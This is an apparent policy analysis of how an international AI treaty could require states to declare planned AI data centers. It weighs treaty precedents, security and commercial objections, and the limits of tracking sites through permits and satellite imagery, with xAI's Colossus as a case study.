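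Rolling reports handle changing plans well. Nobody has to determine the day a company "decided to build", and a company that cancels or shrinks a project can correct its next report without breaking any rule. However, the reports cover "planned" clusters, so a company that preferred not to disclose one could call it undecided until the last moment, and an outsider would find it hard to prove otherwise. The proposal also did not define "developing" a cluster, so it is unclear whether a company would have had to report a building under construction if it did not expect the servers for another year.

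The department was acting on Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order required it to collect reports on large clusters, including their location and total computing power. The legal authority came from the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president gather information on whether American industry can support national defense. So the department justified the reports as a way to learn which AI models defense suppliers could use, how reliable those models were, and what hostile actors might do with similar ones.

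That law would have been a difficult basis for a treaty. The act prohibits the government from disclosing what companies submit unless the president determines that withholding it would harm national defense, so the United States could not simply have forwarded the reports to an international agency, let alone to China. The duty to report also applied to American companies and their foreign branches, wherever the cluster was, whereas a treaty would probably put the duty on the host state. That difference could be useful, since the US government could compare its own record of American clusters abroad with the host's declaration.

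The quarterly reports never became mandatory. The department conducted one compulsory survey of AI companies in January 2024, but President Trump revoked the executive order on January 20, 2025, before the department had issued a final rule. A government that wanted to promise other states regular forecasts would need a firmer basis in domestic law than an executive order, which the next president can revoke.

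### Fixed notice periods in older treaties

The Chemical Weapons Convention already uses a fixed notice period. Its Schedule 1 lists the chemicals it controls most tightly, including nerve agents. States may make small amounts for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals and protection against chemical weapons, but only at facilities they declare to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). According to the OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020), a state must declare a new facility at least 180 days before operations begin and provide its location and a detailed technical description.

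The 180 days count back from the start of operation, not from the decision to build, so the rule resembles original Code 3.1. But under the convention, the facility also cannot operate until the state and the OPCW conclude an agreement on how inspectors will monitor it. An inspection follows as soon as possible after the declaration. The state must also give 180 days' notice of planned changes to what it has declared, and must forecast each year's activities at least 90 days before the year begins.

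American companies must report to their own government earlier than that. The Code of Federal Regulations' *New Schedule 1 production facility* requires a company to declare a facility at least 200 days before production starts if it intends to make more than 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes. This leaves officials 20 days to pass the declaration on. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which receives the declaration, also wrote the 2024 proposal on AI. An AI treaty that required 14 days' notice of chip transfers would need a similar margin, so companies would have to report perhaps a month ahead.

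The convention also shows the problems that can arise when a threshold changes. In November 2019 its members added new chemicals to Schedule 1, with effect from June 2020. Some states might already have been working with those chemicals at facilities that they had never had to declare. The convention set no deadline for such cases, so the OPCW's staff gave these states until October 2, 2020, when the forecast for the following year was due. The staff also did not require declared facilities already using the new chemicals to pause for 180 days after reporting a change. Each time an AI treaty lowered its computing threshold, it would immediately cover some clusters already in operation, which would also need a deadline.

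A chemical facility of this kind is small, and a state may have only one for protective purposes, so half a year's notice is a small burden. A large AI cluster earns far more and depends on a faster supply chain. Still, requiring notice 180 days before operation need not delay a data center, because the developer could file the declaration during construction. The developer might not know by then exactly which chips it would receive, so a treaty would have to let it correct the figures later.

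Military exercises offer a precedent for giving notice of an activity, and so perhaps for giving notice of training runs. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, European and North American states agreed to notify one another of major maneuvers at least 21 days in advance. The notice covered the purpose, the forces involved, the area and the approximate dates. The Stockholm Document of 1986 lengthened the period to 42 days, and the Vienna Document kept it. The members of what is now the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe first adopted the Vienna Document in 1990. Its 2011 edition also provides for observers at some exercises and for annual calendars of planned exercises.

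These notices are meant to keep a neighbor from mistaking an exercise for an attack, not to limit what anyone may do. Scher and colleagues have a similar aim for the second stage of their path, when the United States and China would notify each other of major training runs so that neither reads rapid progress in AI as a sign of coming aggression. But the Helsinki commitment was political, not legally binding, and it let states give shorter notice of maneuvers arranged late. AI companies often change their training schedules at short notice, so many runs might qualify for a similar exception.

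### If the building is already finished

The obvious objection to declaring later is that notice would come too late to change anything. Two weeks before the chips arrive, the owner has already finished the halls, fixed the cable routes and signed equipment contracts. A treaty partner who objected to the site's size or location would be asking the owner to write off a large investment.

The objection about money is only partly right, because most of the budget goes to chips and other IT equipment, which an owner can install elsewhere or sell. The MIRI draft relies on this, since its 120-day deadline assumes that owners of small clusters can move their chips into larger data centers and keep using them remotely, as cloud customers already do. A reactor can't be moved this way. But the shell and its power supply are still a large investment, and a government that has just celebrated a site's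 opening will not want it to stand empty.

The objection is stronger for layout. Owners could retrofit some monitoring devices, and inspectors can examine any building. But under the draft, states should avoid keeping AI chips in the same facility as unrelated computers, because mixing them might make it harder to verify what the chips are doing. Scher and colleagues do not insist on this, since mixed facilities are common today. An architect can separate the two cheaply at the design stage, whereas separating them in a finished building may require new walls, cabling and cooling. Early notice would help here, and a late trigger offers no real substitute.

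Other states could still ask questions before the chips arrived. In the treaty text on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, any party may raise a concern about an "ambiguous situation", and the other government must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain within five days. If the answer is unsatisfactory, a majority of the Executive Council can order a challenge inspection, and the host must open the site within 24 hours. A state that saw a row of very large halls on a satellite image could use this procedure, but it could not accuse the host of breaking a duty to declare, and an inspection would find only empty halls.

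The best reply from those who favor counting chips is that early declaration misses the sites that matter most, because a government that wants to hide a data center will leave it off any list of plans. Chip monitoring begins at the factory and continues until inspectors see the chips installed at a declared facility, so a shipment that never turns up there is suspicious even if nobody knows where it went. Controlling chips also affects states outside the treaty, which have no duty to declare anything, because under the MIRI draft members would normally refuse to sell them AI chips.

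This reply is persuasive for new chips but much less so for chips that owners already have. Scher and colleagues reject monitoring only new production because the danger comes from the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. They also expect each great power to assume that the other is hiding chips. They acknowledge that a government that deliberately sabotaged its own inventory might succeed, and they rely on intelligence, whistleblowers and challenge inspections to catch it. A list of planned data centers would make that easier.

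## The case against declaring plans at all

A government could accept every monitoring device in the MIRI draft and still refuse to tell other states where it plans to build, because of what others might do with the information. An enemy might bomb the listed sites, a competitor might use the list to outbid the developer, and a rival government might build faster in response or sabotage the project. Generals would also want to keep their own clusters off the list. No published work appears to make this case in full for AI data centers. Much of it therefore comes from nuclear and missile treaties, and from the war that reached the Gulf's data centers in 2026.

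### Data centers as targets

In March 2026, a day after the United States and Israel began striking Iran, drones directly hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and another landed near an Amazon site in Bahrain and damaged it. Amazon confirmed this but did not say whose drones they were, according to Fox LA's *Iranian drone strikes on Amazon data centers expose cloud industry's vulnerability*. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* reports that Iran had aimed them at American data centers. The strikes started fires, and the water used to put them out caused further damage. More than six months later, one site in Abu Dhabi and one in Bahrain were still mostly offline.

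These were ordinary cloud facilities. AI data centers tend to be far larger, which makes them easier to hit, and each gigawatt costs an estimated $50 billion or more. On April 3, Iran's Revolutionary Guards threatened one still under construction, the Stargate site in Abu Dhabi. In a video, they zoomed in on the site and boasted that hiding it on Google's maps had not worked (IBTimes UK, *Iran Threatens OpenAI's Stargate AI Data Centre in Abu Dhabi*, 2026). Iran has since repeated its threats against American AI infrastructure, according to *Iran threatens to turn America's AI boom into an economic nightmare* (Stephen, 2026).

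Iran would have learned almost nothing new about the Stargate site from a treaty notice. The Emirates' leaders had unveiled the whole 5-gigawatt complex in May 2025, with President Trump present. The usual reply to the targeting objection is that satellites will reveal any large site anyway, and that is true of a campus like this one.

It is weaker for the sites the Emirates now have in mind. In September 2026, six people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the government was revising its plans because of the war (The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, 2026). *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) describes the new plan as a network of smaller, hardened sites in place of a single ten-square-mile campus. Officials have also suggested building underground. Outsiders would find such sites harder to locate, so a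 list with exact coordinates would undo some of the protection the government was paying for.

The risk of declaring plans depends largely on who receives the list. Iran would see an Emirati declaration only if both countries belonged to the treaty or if somebody leaked it. A small agreement among allies would carry little risk, but one that aimed for nearly universal membership would give the list to some states' enemies. Declaring a site also does not protect it from attack, as the bombing of Iran's declared nuclear sites in June 2025 showed.

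### The India-Pakistan lists

India and Pakistan exchange lists of nuclear sites so that neither will attack them. *Through the Sands of Time* (Akhtar and Neog, 2024) recounts how Israel's 1981 strike on Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi reactor, made Pakistan fear for its own plants. On December 31, 1988, the two governments signed an agreement that bars each from taking part in any action meant to damage the other's nuclear installations. It also requires each to give the other the latitude and longitude of its own installations every January 1. *India and Pakistan Exchange Lists of Nuclear Assets* (Husain, 2026) reports that the 2026 exchange was the 35th in a row. It took place less than eight months after the two countries fought in May 2025.

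Some critics argue that the lists would help an aggressor plan a surprise attack. Mehmood (2024) replies in *Assessing the Efficacy of the India-Pakistan Agreement on Prohibition of Attack* that the lists are too vague for that. The governments do not publish them, but the 1999 lists are available and give coordinates only in degrees and minutes. Mehmood calculates that each site could lie anywhere within a circle three to six kilometers in radius, or up to 113 square kilometers in area. For some sensitive sites, the governments give only the coordinates of a nearby town.

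Neither country is known to have attacked the other's nuclear sites since 1988, but the lists may not be the reason. Both have nuclear weapons and would fear retaliation and fallout. Mehmood supposes that each military marks the listed coordinates as off-limits in its weapons and plans, but outsiders can't check this. More than thirty years of exchanges are better evidence that the lists do no visible harm than that they protect anything.

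Data centers would fit this model poorly in some respects. An attack on a data center would not spread radiation to the attacker's own territory, as an attack on a reactor can. The 1977 protocols to the Geneva Conventions specially protect dams, dikes and nuclear power stations because of what they could release, but do not list data centers. India proposed in 1994 and again in 1998 to extend its agreement with Pakistan to cities and economic targets. Pakistan refused, partly because its conventional forces are weaker and it relies on the threat to such targets to deter an invasion. A pledge not to attack data centers would be much closer to that proposal than to the agreement Pakistan signed.

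The two kinds of list also have different purposes. If India leaves a site off its list, that site simply isn't protected. Mehmood reads the agreement as letting each government choose which sites to include, and NTI's *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement* notes that the agreement has no compliance measures and that each side has questioned whether the other's list is complete. An AI declaration is meant to help other states notice undeclared sites, so it would lose most of its value if governments could leave sites off or give only the nearest town.

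### What competitors could learn

A developer most needs secrecy before it has secured land and power for a site. If a government notified its treaty partners at that stage and the plans leaked, landowners could raise their prices and other companies could ask the utility for the same capacity. Losing the grid connection could hurt the developer far more than paying extra for land, because delays are so expensive. Developers already try to prevent such leaks, for instance with non-disclosure agreements.

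Competitors could also infer a company's strategy from its planned capacity. A notice of a new 1-gigawatt campus would show roughly when the company expected to need chips and, at the Abilene site's ratio of power to chips, that it expected to need well over 400,000 of them. Chip suppliers could use this in price negotiations. Officials in several countries would also hold information that could move share prices.

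Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information through verification among the drawbacks of their proposal. They accept this drawback because they think a race to superintelligence would be much worse. This reasoning is unlikely to persuade a company that doubts the danger, or a government negotiating a more modest treaty.

A better reply is to require the declaration later. If the duty began once the developer had its major permits and a confirmed source of power, declaring would no longer put its land or its place in the queue at risk. By then much of the information may already be public. Chip orders, tenants and later phases would still be sensitive, but the first notice could leave them out. Early declarations of tenants can be unreliable anyway. Emirati and American officials boasted that OpenAI would eventually take 20% of the Abu Dhabi complex, yet OpenAI had not signed a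 lease by September 2026, according to Hindustan Times.

Governments already collect private information about data centers without publishing it. The European Union, for example, requires the owners of all but the smallest to report their energy use and publishes only combined figures. Under a treaty, though, some of the governments receiving the notices would have companies of their own in the same market. The risk of those companies seeing the information would be much lower if the notices went to an agency whose staff owed a duty of confidentiality than if Washington and Beijing exchanged them directly.

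### Rivals who build faster or strike first

A government that learns in 2027 of another country's data center due to open in 2030 has three years to respond. It could approve a larger one, relax its permit rules or buy up electrical transformers. If it had learned only when the chips arrived, it would have started later, so early notice could speed up the race that the treaty was meant to slow.

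The opposing argument is that secrecy speeds up a race more than declarations do, because governments that know little assume the worst. In the late 1950s, American intelligence predicted that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles. Satellite photographs showed in 1961 that it had only a handful, but by then the United States had begun a large buildup, and it went on to deploy a thousand Minuteman missiles. An accurate Soviet declaration might have weakened the case for that program. Scher and colleagues similarly assume that every party will want assurance that the others have no secret AI projects, and treat providing it as a main purpose of their agreement.

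Which effect is stronger probably depends on what the plans show. A modest list would reassure a rival that had feared a huge secret program, but a list showing that one country was about to triple its computing power would alarm its rivals. The United States might well be that country. Without a limit on what states may build, each side could learn from the exchange how much it has to build to keep up.

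The danger of sabotage or attack is greater if governments expect AI to be decisive. Scher and colleagues warn in passing that AI capabilities that undermine deterrence could encourage first strikes. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang went further in 2025, describing a form of deterrence in which states sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance. The sabotage would begin with covert operations and cyberattacks and could escalate to strikes on data centers. A list of planned sites would make such threats easier to carry out. Under the MIRI draft, the coalition would disrupt the development of superintelligence if necessary, so a government that expected to break the rules would have particular reason to keep its sites off the list.

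Attackers have often preferred unfinished nuclear plants. According to Mehmood, Iran attacked an Iraqi reactor under construction in 1980, and Israel destroyed reactors that were not yet operating in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. Early notice of a planned data center would give an enemy more time to attack it before it was finished. But an enemy would have less reason to strike early than with a reactor. A finished reactor contains radioactive fuel, which makes bombing it much more dangerous. A data center contains no such fuel, and bombing its halls while they were empty would delay the project but destroy few of its chips.

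Quiet sabotage is a more plausible use of early information. An intelligence service that knew the floor plan and the contractors could plant listening devices or tamper with power equipment during construction. The location and planned megawatts alone would help it much less. Mehmood suggests a separate agreement between India and Pakistan against cyberattacks on nuclear sites. A similar clause for declared data centers would be easy to add, although states find it hard to prove who is behind a cyberattack.

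### Military clusters

Governments have already exempted military AI from other rules. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, and the Council of Europe's AI convention excludes matters of national defense. States that host large military clusters would almost certainly ask for the same exemption in a treaty on data centers.

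An exemption for military sites could also undermine the rule for civilian ones. Other states could still ask about an undeclared data center, but if "it is military" is an acceptable answer, the government could end the inquiry by saying so. The same chips can train a model for a company or an army, and the buildings look alike from above. Private operation doesn't show that a site is civilian either, since firms such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft operate most of the data centers that hold military data, according to NDTV's *Drone Strikes On Middle East Data Centres Signal Pivot In Next-Gen Warfare*. A government could therefore call a rented data center military indefinitely.

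The best reply is that a state can declare where a site is without admitting what it is for. Neither India nor Pakistan acknowledged a weapons program in 1988, and their agreement covers enrichment and reprocessing plants whatever their purpose. Mehmood reports one reading of its phrase "installations/facilities" in which "installations" means military sites and "facilities" means peaceful ones, which would let the text cover both without saying so. An AI treaty could likewise require states to declare the location and megawatts of every site above the threshold, but not who uses it.

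Some governments would still refuse, and a treaty could then limit the exemption. The IAEA's 1972 model agreement lets a state withdraw nuclear material from inspection for certain military uses, such as submarine reactors, but the state must first make an arrangement with the agency and keep it informed of the total quantity. For AI, each state might receive a fixed allowance of undeclared capacity, measured in megawatts or H100-equivalents. Other states would have to trust that nobody had exceeded it, and a large allowance would leave room for a frontier training run.

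### How confidential declarations could work

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union gave each other far more information about more sensitive sites. START I, the 1991 treaty that cut their long-range nuclear weapons, came with a separate agreement covering the coordinates of declared facilities and diagrams of the sites that inspectors could visit. The United States did not normally classify this information about its own facilities, but the Soviet Union wanted to keep it from the public, so both governments agreed not to release the agreement's text, according to the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Related Agreements*, posted by the Federation of American Scientists. The US Senate received the text, the annexes and a classified analysis, so legislators could examine the data before they voted on the treaty.

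The two sides set the rules for later notices separately. Under the US State Department's *Releasability of Information Contained in Notifications* (2002), neither could ever publish the coordinates of a site. Each could publish most other information, including that the other had begun to build a missile silo, three months after the activity had ended. The sender could demand a longer delay for some notices, such as those about movements of mobile missiles. Officials who needed the information for treaty work could see it throughout.

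START I offers weaker support for requiring countries to declare data centers when they decide to build them. A country had to report a new silo within five days after digging began, and a new missile factory at least 90 days before the first missile left it, according to the US State Department's *Protocol on Notifications Relating to the Treaty*. Each side also had to tell the other by February 1 of each year how many missiles and bombers of each type it planned to have deployed at the end of that year. An AI treaty could similarly require each country to forecast its total computing capacity every year, but disclose the location of each site only after construction started.

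START I and the India-Pakistan lists suggest how a state could release the details of a data center in stages. The timetable below is an extrapolation, not an existing proposal.

| Stage | What treaty partners receive | What the public may learn |
|---|---|---|
| Permits and power secured | Region, planned megawatts and expected opening year | Nothing from the treaty |
| Ground broken | Coordinates to the nearest minute, number of halls | Nothing from the treaty |
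| Months before chips arrive | Exact location and floor plans, for the assigned inspectors only | Nothing from the treaty |
| After the site opens | Chip counts and changes | National totals, three months later |

Coordinates to the nearest minute place a site within a kilometer or two, which is usually enough to match a large campus to a satellite image, but not in places such as Northern Virginia, where many data centers stand close together. START I let either side ask how to tell apart two locations that looked alike and were within one minute of each other. The other side had 15 days to answer, with more precise coordinates if necessary.

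The OPCW has longer experience with companies' secrets, because much of what states declare to it comes from private chemical plants. It sorts confidential information into three grades, from "restricted" to "highly protected", and gives staff access according to what their work requires. A similar system would largely answer the commercial objection. It would also help against an enemy outside the treaty, unless someone stole the list, and a hostile intelligence service would certainly try.

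Delayed publication protects a developer from speculators and competitors but not from the governments that have already received the notice. No restriction on access helps a state that fears its treaty partners. The United States and the Soviet Union could accept this risk because each already targeted the other's missile sites and had satellites to find them. China might be less willing to give Washington the location of a small, hardened data center that American satellites had missed.

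A government could use cryptography to declare a planned site without revealing it. For each site, it would write a short record of the location, developer and megawatts and add a long random number. It would then run both through a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a short code and is practically impossible to reverse. Its partners would receive only the codes. If satellites later showed an unexplained data hall, the government would give them the record and random number for that site. The partners would repeat the calculation, and a matching code would prove that the government had declared the site before anyone asked.

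Partners would still learn how many projects a country had, but not where they were or how big, so the codes would be of little use to an attacker or a competitor. Inspectors could not use them to prepare, either. A dishonest government could also submit codes for hundreds of places where it might build one day, and open whichever record it needed. Drafters could limit the number of codes and let partners open a few at random each year. This would expose codes for sites with no planned project, but it would also reveal the location of some real sites.

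## The case for relying on permits and other public records instead

Iran's Revolutionary Guards found the Stargate site in Abu Dhabi without a treaty notice. If the largest AI data centers are that easy to find, an agreement might not need to require states to announce them. Governments could watch construction by satellite, read developers' filings with local authorities, and ask about anything suspicious. No state would have to give its plans to a rival, so most of the objections about targeting and trade secrets would no longer apply.

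None of the published AI treaty drafts seems to rely on observation alone. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight detailed proposals. Six include satellite surveillance, but seven include a register of where chips are. Anyone arguing for observation alone has to draw on parts of these proposals and on older treaties.

Older arms control treaties support this approach. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missiles and missile defenses, and each checked on the other using its own satellites and other intelligence, known as national technical means. Neither let inspectors in or had to give the other a list of its launch sites. Each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide things from them. The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues copies both promises, alongside a register of chips. A more modest agreement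 could keep the promises without the register.

The promise not to conceal would matter a good deal, because a state that put a false factory roof over a row of cooling units would break the agreement whatever the building contained. But the 1972 negotiators added that neither side had to change its existing construction practices. An AI agreement would probably need the same exception, because some ordinary data centers already have no visible cooling equipment.

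### Which sites outsiders can find

Scher and colleagues argue on physical grounds that sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide and that intelligence services can probably find those with around 10,000. Each H100 draws 700 watts, and the owner has to remove the resulting heat. A site with 10,000 of them usually covers a lot of ground, has its own substation and gives off heat that infrared sensors can detect. Large transmission lines are visible even in publicly available images. An owner could bury the lines, but the digging would be slow and visible.

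An appendix to the draft rates each method by cluster size. The ratings below are for states checking on each other. The last column gives the time a cluster of that size would need to perform 10²⁴ operations, the most the draft allows for one training run.

| H100-equivalents | Satellites and aircraft | Monitoring power use | Tracing chip sales | Days to reach 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
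| 100,000 | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | Somewhat useful | No rating | Very useful | 11.7 |
| 100 | No rating | No rating | Very useful | 117 |

Outside observation alone could not enforce the MIRI draft, because satellites might well miss a cluster of 1,000 chips, which would pass the draft's limit in under two weeks. The same cluster would need more than three years to reach the higher threshold of 10²⁶ operations in the 2024 US proposal. A cluster of 10,000 chips would need about four months, but satellites have a good chance of finding it. Outside observation might therefore be enough for an agreement that covered only the largest training runs, provided that nobody could link many small clusters into one.

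Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, which they equate with roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. Below that size, facilities look more like ordinary buildings, and there are many more buildings to check. They conclude that finding hidden sites is the first part of an AI agreement to become unworkable as thresholds fall, while monitoring declared sites and tracking new chips remain workable at lower thresholds.

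The size of the smallest data center that satellites can detect is probably more stable in megawatts than in chips, because satellites show cooling and power equipment. When a new generation of chips does twice as much computing per watt, a 10-megawatt building can hold 20,000 H100-equivalents instead of 10,000. The amount of computing that a state could hide will therefore grow even if satellite detection gets no worse.

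Some chips are already hard to locate. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips it counted worldwide to the companies that own them. It attributed 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't tell you which building it is in. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, and permits will not show where those are.

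Satellite images are also poor at showing what a building is for. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), another MIRI report, rates satellites as ready to detect data center construction but unlikely to tell an AI data center from any other kind. They may even confuse data centers with other industrial buildings. Infrared images can help once the site is running, because a data center whose chips work around the clock may stay within a narrow range of temperatures all day, but an empty hall gives no such signal.

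Baker and colleagues point out that data centers need many specialized components besides chips, so the public statements and private records of the companies that sell them could also reveal a hidden site. A foreign government could read the public statements, but it would need the host's help, or spies, to get the private records.

### What developers have to file

Satellites become useful once a developer clears the land, but the developer files some paperwork earlier. In the United States, a developer typically seeks land and building approvals from a city or county, and air and water permits from a state or local agency. The order varies from place to place.

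| File | When the developer usually submits it | What an outsider can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Rezoning or land-use application | Before construction, often before the land purchase is final | Acreage, rough layout, height of buildings, expected noise |
| Site plan and building permits | Shortly before each phase | Floor area, number of halls, contractors |
| Water permits | Just before clearing land, then again for cooling water | Start of earthworks, amount of water for cooling |
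| Air permits | Before installing generators or turbines | Number and size of the generators, address, owner |

A developer whose land already has the right zoning can skip rezoning and the public hearing that usually follows. The permits and other public records for a project do not have to mention chips.

Air permits are the most useful of the four because almost every data center has backup diesel generators, which pollute when they run. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, an air permit gives at least the number of generators and the capacity of each. The application often contains much more, such as blueprints, the address, the owner and the number of buildings planned. OPB's *How we reported the story about emissions from data center generators* (2026) used such permits to study 14 large Amazon data centers in a 30-mile stretch along the Columbia River in eastern Oregon. Each has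 a state permit, even though its generators need to run only about 12 hours a year for maintenance.

The Clean Air Act regulates a plant by what it could emit, so a data center's large bank of diesel generators might count as a major source of pollution, which needs a stricter permit, even if it hardly ever runs. Williams Mullen's *Frequently Asked Air Questions (FAAQs)* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that data centers typically get "synthetic minor" permits instead. The owner accepts a legal limit, for instance on operating hours, that keeps possible emissions below the threshold for a major source. The review is then usually quicker and attracts less public attention, which gives outsiders less early warning.

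### Counting data centers from generator permits

Permit files are good enough for a national count of data centers. Business Insider (2026) asked all 50 states and Washington, DC, for the air permits of data centers' backup generators. Its reporters used the permits to identify each site's location and owner and to estimate its power use. The first edition of the count, in 2025, found 1,240 data centers that companies had built or had permission to build by the end of 2024.

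Business Insider's *US Data Center Power Use Set to Jump 50%* (2026) estimates that data centers with permits issued through 2025 would together use between 224 and 359 terawatt-hours of electricity a year if they all opened. Both ends of the range are about 50% higher than a year earlier. Most of the power would go to sites of 40 megawatts or more. The reporters also found at least 20 permits for power plants meant to serve particular data centers. These plants may be a better sign of a very large AI cluster than the diesel generators are.

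The range is wide because generator capacity is only a loose guide to power use. Owners install spares, and a building may open half empty. According to Breathe Project, a clean-air campaign, data centers nationwide used about 200 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 23 gigawatts on average, while their diesel generators could supply an estimated 55 gigawatts. Virginia alone had permitted more than 10,500 generators for data centers by the end of 2025, with a total capacity of 27 gigawatts.

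Sizing sites by their backup generators can also lead an analyst to underestimate some of the largest AI sites, which matter most for an AI agreement. Epoch AI warns that backup capacity at these sites is sometimes much lower than peak demand, and increasingly so. An owner who trains models can stop for a few hours in a power cut more easily than a bank can.

Still, the count shows that a newspaper can do much of what a declaration scheme would do without any treaty, at least in one country. It depended on public-records laws in 51 jurisdictions and on reporters patient enough to file the requests. It covers only permits already issued, so it omits projects that have just bought their land.

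### From a photograph to a number of chips

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes an open database that uses permits and satellite images to track the construction, power and computing capacity of the largest AI data centers. When the hub began in November 2025, it covered about 15% of the AI computing capacity that chipmakers had delivered worldwide, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. By November 6, 2026, Epoch estimated its coverage at 45%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 78%.

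The search usually starts with a news story or a company announcement rather than satellite images. After reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, the researchers found a large patch of freshly cleared land in free satellite images of the county. Sharper images showed buildings that matched those at a known Amazon data center in Indiana. The researchers sometimes find sites by accident, as when they came across new Amazon and Microsoft data centers while looking for a Meta data center in New Albany, Ohio.

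Three features in combination distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse: rows of cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators, and a substation. The cooling units are also the basis for estimating size, because every watt that the chips consume has to leave the building as heat. Epoch estimates each unit's capacity from the number and width of its fans, using the specifications of hundreds of products, and then calculates:

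IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Images of a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, show seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each, from which a model estimates a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit for the same building lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute. That is about 212 megawatts at the industry's usual conversion of 3 gallons a minute per cooling ton and 4,396 watts per ton.

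The next step, from power to chips, involves more guesswork:

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × overhead for the rest of the server and network)

With an overhead factor of 1.74 and a chip rated at 1,000 watts, 100 megawatts would power about 57,000 chips. But Epoch seldom knows which chips a site holds. It usually infers them from what the owner was buying about a quarter earlier, so the estimate would be wrong if the owner installed different chips.

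Epoch reports that about 80% of its estimates of IT power should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Its six sources for Abilene put each building's total power between 139 and 190 megawatts. This is accurate enough for an early-warning system, but the mistakes can be large. When the researchers mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, the model gave 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard design has no obvious fans outside, and such a building can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's own AI chips.

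Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images reveal little about the number of chips in a data center, their type or the power they use. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* cites their argument and accepts that ordinary satellite images cannot show chips indoors, but says the images can help check construction progress and produce broad estimates. The report focuses on sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts because smaller ones may occupy existing buildings in cities.

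Another limit for a treaty is that Epoch's database lists a planned data center only after construction has started, and only if the project has a good chance of completion. Most of its forecasts therefore reach only two or three years ahead. Information about projects that haven't broken ground comes from rumors and whatever permits are online. Epoch also often can't tell who uses a site, because AI companies rent capacity under secret contracts.

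Permits are also a poor guide to schedules. Random Chaos' *Satellite imagery shows 40% of US AI data centers will miss 2026* (2026) summarizes an analysis by SynMax, which compared images with permit filings and found that nearly 40% of the US projects due for completion in 2026 were running more than three months late. Sites tied to Microsoft, Oracle and OpenAI had too little cleared ground and foundation work to meet their stated dates. An analyst who relied on the filings would have expected these projects too early, which is safer than expecting them too late.

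### Colossus

The more dangerous mistake is to expect a cluster too late, and xAI's Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee, shows how that can happen. In March 2024 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, chose an empty former Electrolux factory for the site. The local chamber of commerce announced the project on June 5, and some city council members complained that they hadn't been told beforehand. By June 12, satellite images showed gas turbines at the site, though the county had no air permit for them on file.

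Musk announced on July 22 that training had begun. xAI claims to have built the cluster in 122 days, far less than a new building of that size normally takes. Because xAI reused a factory, it had no land to clear and no shell to put up, which removed much of what an analyst would look for. Less than seven weeks passed between the project's public announcement and the first training run.

The turbines should have appeared in permit records, but officials let xAI run them without a permit in 2024 because they classed them as "temporary" and "mobile", according to Power 107's *NAACP sues xAI over air pollution near Memphis data center*. In April 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, which opposes the project, published aerial thermal images in which 33 turbines appeared to be running. After the center gave formal notice that it would sue on behalf of the NAACP, a civil rights organization,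 xAI removed all but 15. The county health department then gave it a permit for those, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *Natural gas power grab for Musk AI data center in Memphis*. That was in July 2025, about a year after the cluster had started training.

xAI then repeated the method across the state line. Its second data center, Colossus 2, is also in the Memphis area, but the company put the gas turbines for it in Southaven, Mississippi. Epoch's researchers thought that it might have done so to get faster approval, according to TechSpot. The NAACP alleges in a lawsuit that xAI and a subsidiary called MZX Tech installed 27 turbines there between August and December 2025 without an air permit. Southern Environmental Law Center's *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI* dates the first public sign of them to November 2025, when neighbors began to complain about the noise.

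The legal response has been slow. On December 15, 2025, the local air pollution board dismissed the appeals over the first site as moot. On January 9, 2026, the US Environmental Protection Agency revised its rules and stated that even portable or temporary turbines need permits. The NAACP filed its suit on April 14 and asked for penalties of up to $124,400 a day, according to Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Launches Clean Air Lawsuit Over xAI ‘Colossus’ Data Center* (2026). Mississippi's regulators moved to permit 41 turbines at Southaven, and the plan's opponents appealed (People of Color in Tech, *NAACP Sues Elon Musk’s xAI Over Pollution From Data Centers*, 2026). The Trump administration tried to have the NAACP's lawsuit dismissed, but the court refused, according to *The Battle to Stop the AI Industry’s Illegal Pollution* by Earthjustice, which represents the NAACP in the case.

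Even the maximum penalty for one continuing violation would be about $45 million a year, less than a tenth of what Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate a year's delay costs a 100-megawatt data center. A developer might well build first and apply for the permit later. If developers do this, air permits will not give early notice of the projects where speed matters most.

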